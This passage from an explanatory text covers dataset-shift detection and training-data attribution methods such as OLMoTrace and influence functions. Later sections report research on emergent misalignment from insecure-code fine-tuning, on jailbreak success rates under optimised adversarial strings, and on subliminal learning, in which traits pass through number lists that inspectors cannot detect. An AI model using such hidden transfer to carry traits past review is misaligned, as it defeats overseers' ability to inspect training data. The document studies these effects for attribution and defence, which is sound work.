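Another way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. The developer trains it on half of the old data and half of the new, then measures its accuracy on the rest. With 100 inputs in each sample, 100 remain for the test. If the classifier gets 65 of them right, a binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.004. No permutation test is needed, because the held-out inputs are separate observations that weren't used in training.

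A classifier can learn which differences separate the samples, whereas the nearest-neighbour test depends on a fixed distance that also includes irrelevant differences. But training the classifier uses half the data, which is a serious disadvantage when samples are small. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) measured this disadvantage. The study altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing a class, and recorded how often each method detected the shift at a significance level of 5%. It did not include the nearest-neighbour test.

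| New images | Classifier that separates old from new | Tests on pixels | Tests on class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 21% | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 54% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 67% | 72% | 79% |

The tests on class probabilities did best. They use the developer's existing model, which gives each image a probability for each of ten classes. For each class, the program compares the probabilities for the old and new images with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Because any of the ten tests could raise a false alarm, the program reports a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005.

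Changes in class frequencies were hard to detect. When Rabanser and colleagues removed images of one class, the tests on class probabilities detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. With 100 images, the tests detected them 25% of the time, compared with 64% for shifts that affected every image.

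The good results for class probabilities apply mainly to shifts that change what the model predicts. In *Failing Conceptually*, Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell squares, ellipses and hearts apart, which it did perfectly. They then changed the sizes or positions of the shapes. A test on the network's predicted labels never detected these changes, and tests on its class probabilities detected them only in some cases with many images. A test on a compression of the pixels unrelated to the task worked better for changes of position. A nearest-neighbour test has the same weakness if the network's representation has discarded size and position.

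### Examples that describe the difference

Examples can help a developer see what has changed between two datasets, which a p-value doesn't show. But these examples must represent a whole dataset instead of explaining one prediction.

*Examples Are Not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposed a method for choosing such examples. It selects prototypes, which together resemble the dataset as closely as possible, and criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. In a collection of dog photographs, the prototypes might be ordinary dogs and the criticisms dogs in costumes. Without the criticisms, a user would think the collection is more uniform than it is.

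The method relies on a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score that is highest when a and b are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a candidate x, it calculates

w(x) = average k(x, dataset) − average k(x, prototypes)

A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent the part of the dataset around x, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent it. The criticisms are the examples with the largest values of either sign. The same formula can compare two datasets, with the new data in place of the dataset and the old data in place of the prototypes. If a photograph has an average similarity of 0.30 to the new data and 0.05 to the old, its score is 0.25, and it is a good example of what is more common in the new data.

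A classifier that separates old from new data also provides such examples, namely the new inputs it most confidently identifies as new. Rabanser and colleagues found an unexpected shift this way between MNIST's official training and test sets, which are supposed to come from the same distribution. Many of the most distinguishable test images were sixes. Averaging the sixes in each set showed that the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers chose the digit after looking at the data, which makes a low p-value more likely, but correcting for ten digits would hardly matter.

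The most distinguishable examples may all show the same difference, and they don't show what the new inputs replaced. Hinder, Artelt and colleagues, in *Contrasting Explanation of Concept Drift*, address both problems. (They use "concept drift" for any change in the data over time, not only a change in the labelling rule.) Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict from an input whether it came from before or after the change.
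2. Set aside the inputs that are about equally common in both periods.
3. Group the remaining inputs into clusters and choose a typical example from each.
4. Pair each typical example with a similar one that the model assigns to the other period.

In one test, the old data contained the digits 1, 3 and 4, and the new data contained 7, 8 and 4. The method selected 1s, 3s, 7s and 8s and correctly left out the 4s, which appear in both datasets. The pairs make the change easy to see, but they can mislead. The method pairs a particular 1 with a particular 7 only because they look alike, and nothing in the data links them.

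Hinder and colleagues also simulated faults in weather sensors and tested whether the pairs could identify the faulty measurement. They always could when the sensor was stuck at zero. When the fault added random noise, the pairs identified the faulty measurement 91% of the time, and 84% of the measurements they identified were faulty. The researchers had specified which inputs the fault affected, so the method would probably perform worse in practice.

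### Prototypes and influential examples for two datasets

Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) bring together several methods of this kind in *What is Different Between These Datasets?* One takes prototypes from the first dataset, assigns every example in both datasets to its closest prototype, and compares the share of each dataset assigned to each prototype. They used it to compare 16,058 smartwatch recordings of heart activity with 3,000 simulated ones. The simulated recordings were about as close to their prototypes as the real ones, but too few were assigned to two of the prototypes and too many to another. The two underrepresented prototypes showed irregular noise, which suggested how to make the simulator more realistic.

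For sound and images, another method trains a network to tell the two datasets apart and to learn typical examples of each, called prototypes. Babbar and colleagues applied it to 928 recordings of people speaking two sentences and 864 recordings of synthetic voices speaking the same sentences. The network learned four prototypes for the human recordings and three for the synthetic ones, each half a second long. Some of the human prototypes were silent, because the people paused before speaking while the synthetic voices started immediately. The synthetic prototypes had more regular rhythms and smoother changes in loudness.

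The researchers attribute the more varied rhythm and loudness to human nature and suggest adding a random pause to the synthetic speech. But the opening silence could just as well reflect when someone started the recording. The prototypes show how the two sets of files differ but don't explain the cause. A network that can separate the files by an opening silence is also less likely to learn subtler differences.

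Babbar and colleagues built two mammogram datasets to differ in breast density, so the correct answer was known. Each contained 21,675 images of medium-density tissue. One also had 27,224 images of denser tissue, and the other had 27,224 of less dense tissue. The network learned four prototypes for each dataset, from which the researchers identified density as the main difference. They reached the same conclusion with five resampled versions of the data. This shows that the prototypes contained the right information, but the people reading them already knew what to look for. The researchers acknowledge that there is no standard way to evaluate explanations of whole datasets, and that prototypes may not reveal every difference.

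For tables with labels, their method looks for examples that make features matter differently in the two datasets. It fits many nearly optimal decision trees to each dataset and calculates how much each feature contributes to the prediction for each example. A logistic regression is then trained on these contributions to tell the datasets apart. Finally, an influence function estimates which examples, if removed, would make the datasets hardest to tell apart.

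They applied this to predicting loan defaults from credit reports, dividing people into those an outside agency gave a risk score of up to 70 and those it scored higher. Of the 50 most influential people in the higher-scoring group, 44 (88%) had defaulted, compared with 26% of the whole group. Yet their records looked excellent, with long credit histories and almost no late payments. Removing these 50 from about 4,600 people made the importance of several features more similar in the two groups. Influence functions often select unusual or mislabelled examples, so a lender should check these records before concluding that good credit histories mean something different in this group.

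The same method can produce results that are easy to overinterpret. In census data on men and women, the 50 most influential women had an average of 13.4 years of education, and 38 of them earned less than $50,000. Babbar and colleagues describe them as highly educated women who mostly don't earn well. But 24% of them had high incomes, compared with 10% of all the women in the data. One would have to compare them with equally educated men to say that they earn little for their education.

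### Tracing a group's errors to training examples

If a model does badly on a new population, the developer may want to know which training examples are responsible. Attribution scores for single predictions can answer this when the developer adds them up over the failing group. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, do this for groups on which a classifier has low accuracy. They use TRAK to estimate how each training example affects the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation example, then average these scores within each group. The overall score of training example i is

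Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ_g,ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g)

where τ_g,ᵢ is the example's average score for group g and ℓ_g is the model's average loss on that group. The exponential gives more weight to groups with higher losses. Suppose that the losses are 1.5 for old women and 0.5 for old men, so the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A training example with scores of −0.4 for the women and +0.6 for the men gets an overall score of about −0.13. An unweighted average would have been +0.1. D3M removes every example with a negative overall score and retrains the model.

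In one test, the model had to classify photographs of celebrities as young or old. The training data contained 40,000 young women and old men but only 10,000 young men and old women, so the model could use gender as a clue to age. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group in this and three other datasets. For comparison, it includes models trained on data that the researchers balanced by discarding examples from the larger groups.

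| Task | All data | Balanced groups | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| Blond or not | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

On the age task, D3M removed about 10,000 examples, while balancing the groups required removing 30,000. D3M also needs group labels only for the validation data, not for the much larger training set. Its advantage in accuracy is less clear, because a method that keeps all the training data but samples the groups at equal rates also reached 75.6% on the age task, although it needs group labels for training.

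The removed examples also suggest causes. The types of photograph with the lowest scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows. Many of the photographs had wrong labels, such as platinum-blond hair marked as grey. When Jain and colleagues removed all photographs of the five lowest-scoring types, accuracy on the worst group rose to only 68.4%. The description in words therefore captures part of the problem, but the scores of individual examples capture more.

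Retraining without the high-scoring examples gives stronger evidence than a list of them, because it measures the effect of removing them. But it measures this effect for the whole set, so it doesn't show that each removed photograph did harm. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots, tracing their successes and failures to the demonstrations they learned from.

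A developer who wants to use D3M for a new hospital would need correct diagnoses for some of its patients, because the scores depend on which of the model's answers are right. Removing training data also can't teach the model to recognise a disease that the hospital treats but the training data never included.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A detectable shift need not affect accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, using half of the angles as the old data and the other half as the new. Their tests detected the difference, but the model classified the new photographs as well as the old ones. The leaning sixes in MNIST were harmless too. With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart were tested on a million held-out inputs, an accuracy of 50.2% would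 be four standard deviations above guessing.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift does harm by labelling the inputs that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking the model's predictions against those labels. In their experiments, this meant labelling only 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 of the new inputs. Because the method tests the most unusual inputs, it is better as a warning than as an estimate of average accuracy.

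Feature-based explanations offer a way to ignore some harmless shifts without labels. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction's difference from the average among the features. They then train a classifier to tell old from new data by these contributions. For a linear model with independent features, feature j contributes

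aⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

where aⱼ is its weight. If the model ignores a feature, the weight is zero and the contribution stays at zero however much the feature changes. In a simulation with three features, Mougan and colleagues shifted the one that had no connection with the answer. A test on the inputs detected the shift, while tests on the predictions and the contributions did not.

Changes in the contributions aren't always harmful either. Suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and a model has learned this rule from data in which x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2. If the two ranges are swapped in the new data, the contributions change, but the model's predictions are still correct.

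The method's advantage over simpler tests also varies. When Mougan and colleagues gradually increased the correlation between two features, their detector's score tracked the change with a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.18 for a classifier trained on the inputs. But when they gradually added people from an ethnic group absent from the training data, a simple statistical test on the inputs did as well (0.99) as their method (0.98).

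The method describes a shift using features rather than examples. For an income-prediction model trained on Californian data, it identified place of birth as the main difference in the Puerto Rican data. A developer learns from this which column to investigate, but not which people to look at or which training records led the model to rely on that column.

None of these tests can detect a changed labelling rule from unlabelled inputs. In the earlier hypertension example, suppose the threshold falls from 140 to 130 and 15% of patients have readings in between. A model that had learned the old rule perfectly would now be wrong about these patients, yet the readings, the model's predictions and the contributions of its features would have the same distributions as before. Choosing the most unusual patients for labelling wouldn't help, because no patient would look unusual. A random sample of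 100 patients with up-to-date diagnoses would reveal the problem, since the model would be wrong about roughly 15 of them.

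## Tracing an output to its training sources

Suppose a language model writes that the Space Needle opened for the 1962 World's Fair. Someone who calls a web page the source of this sentence may mean that the page was in the training data and contains the same words (presence), that the page is similar to the sentence (resemblance), or that the model would not have written the sentence without training on the page (dependence).

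Establishing presence requires searching the training data itself. Finding the page on the web isn't enough, because the developer may never have collected it, and failing to find it in half the data doesn't rule out its presence in the other half. Establishing resemblance requires only the output, the page and a stated measure of similarity, so an output can resemble even a page written after the model's training ended. Establishing dependence requires a comparison with a model that did not train on the page, or an estimate from a method that has been checked against such comparisons. Presence and resemblance don't establish dependence, since removing one of a thousand pages with the same sentence will probably change nothing.

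### Verbatim matches

Outsiders can rarely check presence, because most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo language models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches all of it. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). Given an answer from the model, the tool takes five steps:

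1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data. A passage may not run past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by their BM25 score against the user's question and the model's answer together.

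The first step is fast because the index lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To match the text from some point in the answer onwards, the program finds where that text would belong in the list. The longest match must be in one of the two neighbouring entries. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so 4.6 trillion entries need only about 42 comparisons. For answers averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds.

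The program measures how distinctive a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Four tokens that each make up 1% of the data give a product of 10⁻⁸. Three tokens that each make up 0.01% give 10⁻¹², so the program ranks the shorter passage higher. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest passages, but this retrieved less relevant documents.

In one example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model solved a competition math problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training. These matches show that the text is in the training data, but not that the model took the line from that document or that it couldn't have done the calculation without it.

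Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, evidence for it or citations. They use the heuristic that training documents with the same wording as the output are likely to be influential, but they evaluated only whether the documents were relevant. A language model rated relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50.

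A verbatim search also misses sources whose wording has changed slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, which leaves short fragments that many documents share. The tool did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages of more than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below that of a competing method. (This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the true source, so it is 100% if the source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.)

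The matches may also be in the less important parts of an answer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. A user who wants to know where the judgement came from will therefore mostly get sources for the text around it. The 1% is not evidence that the decision was independent of the training data, because a decision of a few words can hardly contain a long, distinctive passage.

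### Documents that state a fact

Fact tracing tries to identify the training examples that led a model to produce a given fact, however those examples are worded. Akyürek and colleagues created a benchmark for this in 2022. As Park and colleagues describe the benchmark, the researcher fine-tunes a pretrained language model on a set of abstracts, hiding some of the words for the model to fill in. The benchmark uses only "novel facts", which the model gets right after this fine-tuning but not before, because facts it already got right could have come from its earlier training.

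According to a review by Sindlinger and colleagues, early work by Akyürek and colleagues found that BM25, a plain word search, beat both TracIn and a search by embeddings. In 2025, Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature. It also did worse than BM25 at finding text that states a given fact. In the same year, Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

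One reply is that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that attribution is meant to find causal influence, not shared words. A document that states a fact may have had little effect on the model if many others state it too, and the model may have learned part of the fact from text that never states it. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it returns the same documents whether or not the model learned anything from them.

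The retraining experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues supports the reply, since the model still learned roughly 400 of 660 facts when retrained without the sentences that seemed to teach them. But a defender of a method could also use the reply to excuse any failure, by calling whatever the method ranks highly "influential". Testing the reply requires knowing where the model learned something before looking at the scores.

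### A test with filtered training data

The retraining experiment was part of such a test, which Sindlinger and colleagues published in November 2026. It covered grammatical patterns as well as facts. For each pattern or fact, they compared a model trained on the full corpus with one that started from the same parameters but trained without the sentences in which they could detect that pattern or fact. If only the full model handled a test item correctly, they concluded that it had learned to do so from the removed sentences. They then computed attribution scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact.

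The experiments used GPT-2-type models with up to 356 million parameters. For the grammar tests, the largest model was trained on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and the model passed if it gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. The attribution score was a training sentence's influence on the grammatical sentence minus its influence on the ungrammatical one, so anything the two sentences shared would largely cancel out. The last column of the table gives results for K-FAC, the most consistent of the three attribution methods.

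| Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Pairs used for attribution | Top ten with the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |

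Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help the model connect the pronoun with the boy. Comparing gradients without a curvature correction did worse than K-FAC on all four patterns, with only 12% for "himself".

BM25 scored 100% on "himself", but this is little evidence of influence, because the researchers had found those training sentences by searching for the reflexive pronouns, so another word search was almost certain to find them. On "there are few cars" and "not playing anymore", BM25 did worse than the best attribution method.

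The subtraction also uses an incorrect version of the sentence that differs in one respect, which someone tracing a sentence rarely has. Ranking training sentences by their influence on the grammatical sentence alone gave much worse results for "himself" and "anymore", but made little difference for the other two patterns.

Facts were harder to trace. For the Common Corpus model, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% did. Even 26% is far better than chance, because the search covered five million sentences plus those about the fact, but most of the sentences shown to a user would still not mention both names.

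In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attributed this to their use of cosine similarity, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Other sentences expressed the right relation for the wrong entity, such as the capital of Germany for a question about the capital of France.

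These figures may understate how well the methods did. The researchers counted a sentence as correct only if it contained both names, but many of the removed sentences contained only one. A sentence that mentions only Paris could therefore count as a mistake even if it was among the sentences whose removal made the model fail.

More seriously, some of the facts may not have depended on the removed sentences. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts, but it also correctly answered 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed competing answers. With fewer training sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model may be more likely to name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain these gains, and they trained only one model on each corpus. If it does, some of the 261 losses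 were due to chance too, and no method could have traced them to the removed sentences. The grammar results are less open to this doubt. For "anymore", 33 pairs changed from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right.

### Training on the output

Calculating a gradient for every training example takes a lot of compute, so Berdoz and colleagues reverse the calculation in a method called DABGO. They train the model briefly on its own output and check which training texts this affects. The method relies on the "mirrored influence hypothesis", that if a training text strongly affected an output, training on the output will also strongly affect the model's loss on that text. This must be true for very small steps and a plain gradient dot product, because the product is the same in either order, but it is only an assumption over ten steps.

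DABGO makes two copies of the trained model. One takes ten steps that lower the loss on the generated text, and the other takes ten steps that raise it. Both make smaller changes to parameters that matter a lot for the training data, so that the models don't simply forget what they know. The score of training text x is

score(x) = |loss of x in the first copy − loss of x in the second copy|

A passage with losses of 3.10 and 3.40 in the two copies scores 0.30, while one with losses of 2.80 and 2.82 scores 0.02. Scoring this way avoids computing gradients for individual training texts, but each new output requires two passes through the training data.

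In the main test, Berdoz and colleagues trained the original model for one more step on the highest-ranked texts and measured how much the probability of the output changed. They used two small models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on Project Gutenberg books. The table gives the average change as a percentage of the original probability. Gecko searches by text embeddings.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 10 |
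|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 1.6% | 8.8% | 42.9% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 75.7% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 43.5% | 29.9% | 127.5% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 133.8% | 77.7% | 98.3% | 355.1% |

BM25 did best with a single Wikipedia text, probably because the output shared much of its wording with that text. DABGO's largest lead was on the books, where a passage may influence the output through a style spread over many pages. But the test counts a fall in the output's probability the same as a rise, so a text that makes the output less likely can also count as a success. The test also measures the effect of another training step now, which may differ from the text's effect during the original training.

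Berdoz and colleagues therefore retrained the book model from scratch without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO raised the loss on the output more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is direct evidence that the outputs depended on those passages, and it supports the view that the most influential passages need not be the ones that share the most words with the output. The experiment covered only four outputs. Neighbouring passages in the training data also overlapped by half, so removing one passage left its text in the data through its neighbours. A method that tended to pick neighbouring passages would have completely removed more text.

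### Tracing unsafe behaviour to fine-tuning data

Sources are harder to recognise when the behaviour is a general tendency rather than a specific sentence. Language models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients link these answers to the insecure code. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with the gradients of harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. The table gives the AUROC for ranking insecure examples above secure ones.

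| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |

The connection appeared clearly only in the fine-tuned Mistral model, and it depended on which model supplied the gradients. The fine-tuned Mistral model's gradients gave 0.832 for harmful answers written by Qwen, but the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients gave 0.247 for answers written by Mistral, which means the secure code usually scored higher in that case.

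Even the Mistral result has another possible explanation. The model was fine-tuned on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, and a model's gradients differ between examples it has fitted and examples it has never seen. Repeating the test on a model fine-tuned on the secure code would help separate this effect from a real link to the harmful answers.

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues scored each of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by how similar its gradient was to those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset. They removed the highest-scoring 20% and fine-tuned several models on the rest. For comparison, they also tried removing 20% at random and removing the 20% that a language model judged least safe after reading the text. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker added a specially optimised string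 of characters, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Removal by text | Removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

This shows that the models' vulnerability depended on the removed examples as a group, and text alone would have identified those examples less accurately. All the gradients came from a smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, so the scores carried over to other models in this case. The scores are less reliable further down the ranking. When the researchers removed 40% of the data, the rate for Llama 3.2 1B rose to 39%, about the same as with no removal.

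The experiment doesn't show what made the removed examples harmful. In one collection of mathematics problems, examples with a failed attempt to run code were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. In another, simple requests to write a Python function were 1.74 times as common. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and don't claim that they cause the harm. Removing only the failed code runs and retraining could test whether those runs do.

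### Subliminal learning

Training data can change a model's behaviour without resembling that behaviour. Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before fine-tuning.

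A search of the numbers for the word "owl" would find nothing. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues also asked other language models to identify the trait from the data, without success. Shuffling the numbers within each list largely destroyed the effect, so it depends mainly on the order of the numbers rather than on which numbers appear.

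Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. According to Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, it shows that one small enough training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let the student's parameters be θ and the teacher's θ + δ, where δ is small. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A training step with learning rate η then changes the student's parameters by

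Δθ = η JᵀJδ

The dot product of this change with the direction of the teacher is

δ · Δθ = η ‖Jδ‖²

which is never negative. The argument works only if the two models start out nearly identical, since otherwise δ isn't small and J isn't the same for both. It also covers only a single step, and moving towards the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student will adopt any particular trait.

Later experiments show that the effect is real but unreliable. Egan and colleagues reproduced it with seven new kinds of task. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters. The number of added parameters depends on the rank of the added matrices.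 In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, 50.4% after fine-tuning at rank 32, and only 10.3% at rank 512. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the prompt. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers when the prompt omitted the standard opening instruction that had accompanied its training data.

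Subliminal learning is probably more than an artifact of LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirms that transfer is typically absent when all the parameters are free to change. But adding explicit penalties to the training also produced strong transfer, so LoRA is only one of the constraints that can produce it. Using more data also strengthened the effect.

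Subliminal learning is a good test for attribution methods said to find causes, because the content gives no clue. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) scored number lists by their influence on answers that named the teacher's favourite animal. They then fine-tuned new students on parts of the data and counted how often the students named the animal. They tested three animals on each of three models, averaging ten training runs each time.

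EK-FAC, the best method, worked well with Qwen2.5-3B and dogs. The highest-scoring 30% of lists produced the full effect, as did the highest-scoring 10% of individual tokens. Students trained on the lowest-scoring lists chose dogs less often than the original model did. For elephants the separation was much weaker, and for OLMo-3-7B the scores of whole lists were nearly useless except for dogs. Plain gradient cosines had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

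Comparing several teachers usually worked better at the level of tokens. If teachers with different favourite animals always pick their most likely next token, the numbers they write differ at only about 10% of positions. Training on these "divergence tokens" alone was usually the most effective way to reproduce the trait. Finding them requires teachers with other preferences, which someone investigating an unknown dataset is unlikely to have. Both approaches also require the investigator to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues avoid this by fine-tuning the original model separately on several datasets from the same teacher and looking for a change that all the resulting models share. This can reveal the trait, but it doesn't show which examples carried it.

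For data of this kind, a record of which model generated it may be more useful than inspecting the text, because transfer depends on the teacher and student having nearly the same initial parameters. Hadley and Gultepe point out that even someone who traced a student's love of owls to the right lists of numbers wouldn't see what the numbers have to do with owls. Their experiments suggest that the link is partly accidental. When they added random noise to the parameters that the teacher and student shared, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B.

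## What such an explanation can and cannot say about why

The strongest claim that a list of training examples can support depends on the method that produced the list. The table's example is a photograph that a network labels "dog".

| Method | Strongest claim | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | The model represents these examples and the query alike. | At this layer, the network represents these ten training photographs much as it represents this one. |
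| Gradient similarity | A training step on this example would change the loss on the query. | Another step on this training photograph would make the network more confident in "dog". |
| Influence | Removing this example would change the prediction by about this much. | Without this training photograph, the probability of "dog" would fall by about two percentage points. |

The claim about influence needs to be supported by retraining, because the usual damped formula estimates a different quantity. The claim about neighbours is stronger when the classifier uses those neighbours to make its prediction, because the listed examples then produce the answer.

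None of these claims identifies the feature the model used. If every training photograph of a dog also shows grass, even exact leave-one-out effects would not reveal whether the network relies on the dog or the grass, because removing a photograph removes both.

The claims also don't describe how the model computes its answer. If the most influential documents for the answer to 47 + 38 are pages of sums, the model may have memorised this sum or learned to carry digits. Other methods that explain a model after training have similar gaps. Madsen and colleagues point out that a classifier may be able to read a property from a model's representation, but the model may not use that property.

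### Duplicates and group effects

Even a correct leave-one-out effect can mislead when the training data contain duplicates. If we add a second copy of the point (3, 6) to the earlier least-squares example, the best slope becomes (1 + 4 + 18 + 18)/(1 + 4 + 9 + 9) = 41/23, or about 1.783.

| Removed points | Slope | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.783 | – |
| One copy of (3, 6) | 1.643 | −0.140 |
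| Both copies of (3, 6) | 1.000 | −0.783 |

The two individual effects add up to −0.280, little more than a third of the effect of removing both copies. The gap grows with the number of copies. With ten copies of (3, 6), removing one lowers the slope by less than 0.006, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.947. Small individual scores therefore do not show that the group was unimportant.

Influence functions make the problem worse because they assume that the curvature stays the same. For two copies, they estimate a change of −0.085 for each and −0.170 for the pair, which is less than a quarter of the true effect.

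An obvious response is to score groups of training examples instead of single ones. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning and then surveyed 31 model developers. The developers generally preferred attribution to groups. They also wanted stable explanations that they could adapt to their own hunches when debugging. The study did not test whether group scores helped developers fix a model.

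There are too many possible groups to test them all. A training set of 50,000 images contains about 1.25 billion pairs, so someone has to choose the groups in advance, for example by source, topic or near-identical content. Adding up individual influence scores within a group takes almost no extra compute but repeats the error above. Retraining without the group measures its effect directly, but it takes at least one training run per group, and usually several to average out random variation.

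Shapley values can also divide a group's effect among its training examples. They average each example's contribution over the subsets of the data it could join. If the points (1, 1) and (2, 2) are always present, the first copy of (3, 6) to join raises the slope by 0.643 and the second raises it by 0.140. Each copy gets the average, 0.391, and the two values add up to the pair's total effect of 0.783. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one copy, which lowers the slope by only 0.140.

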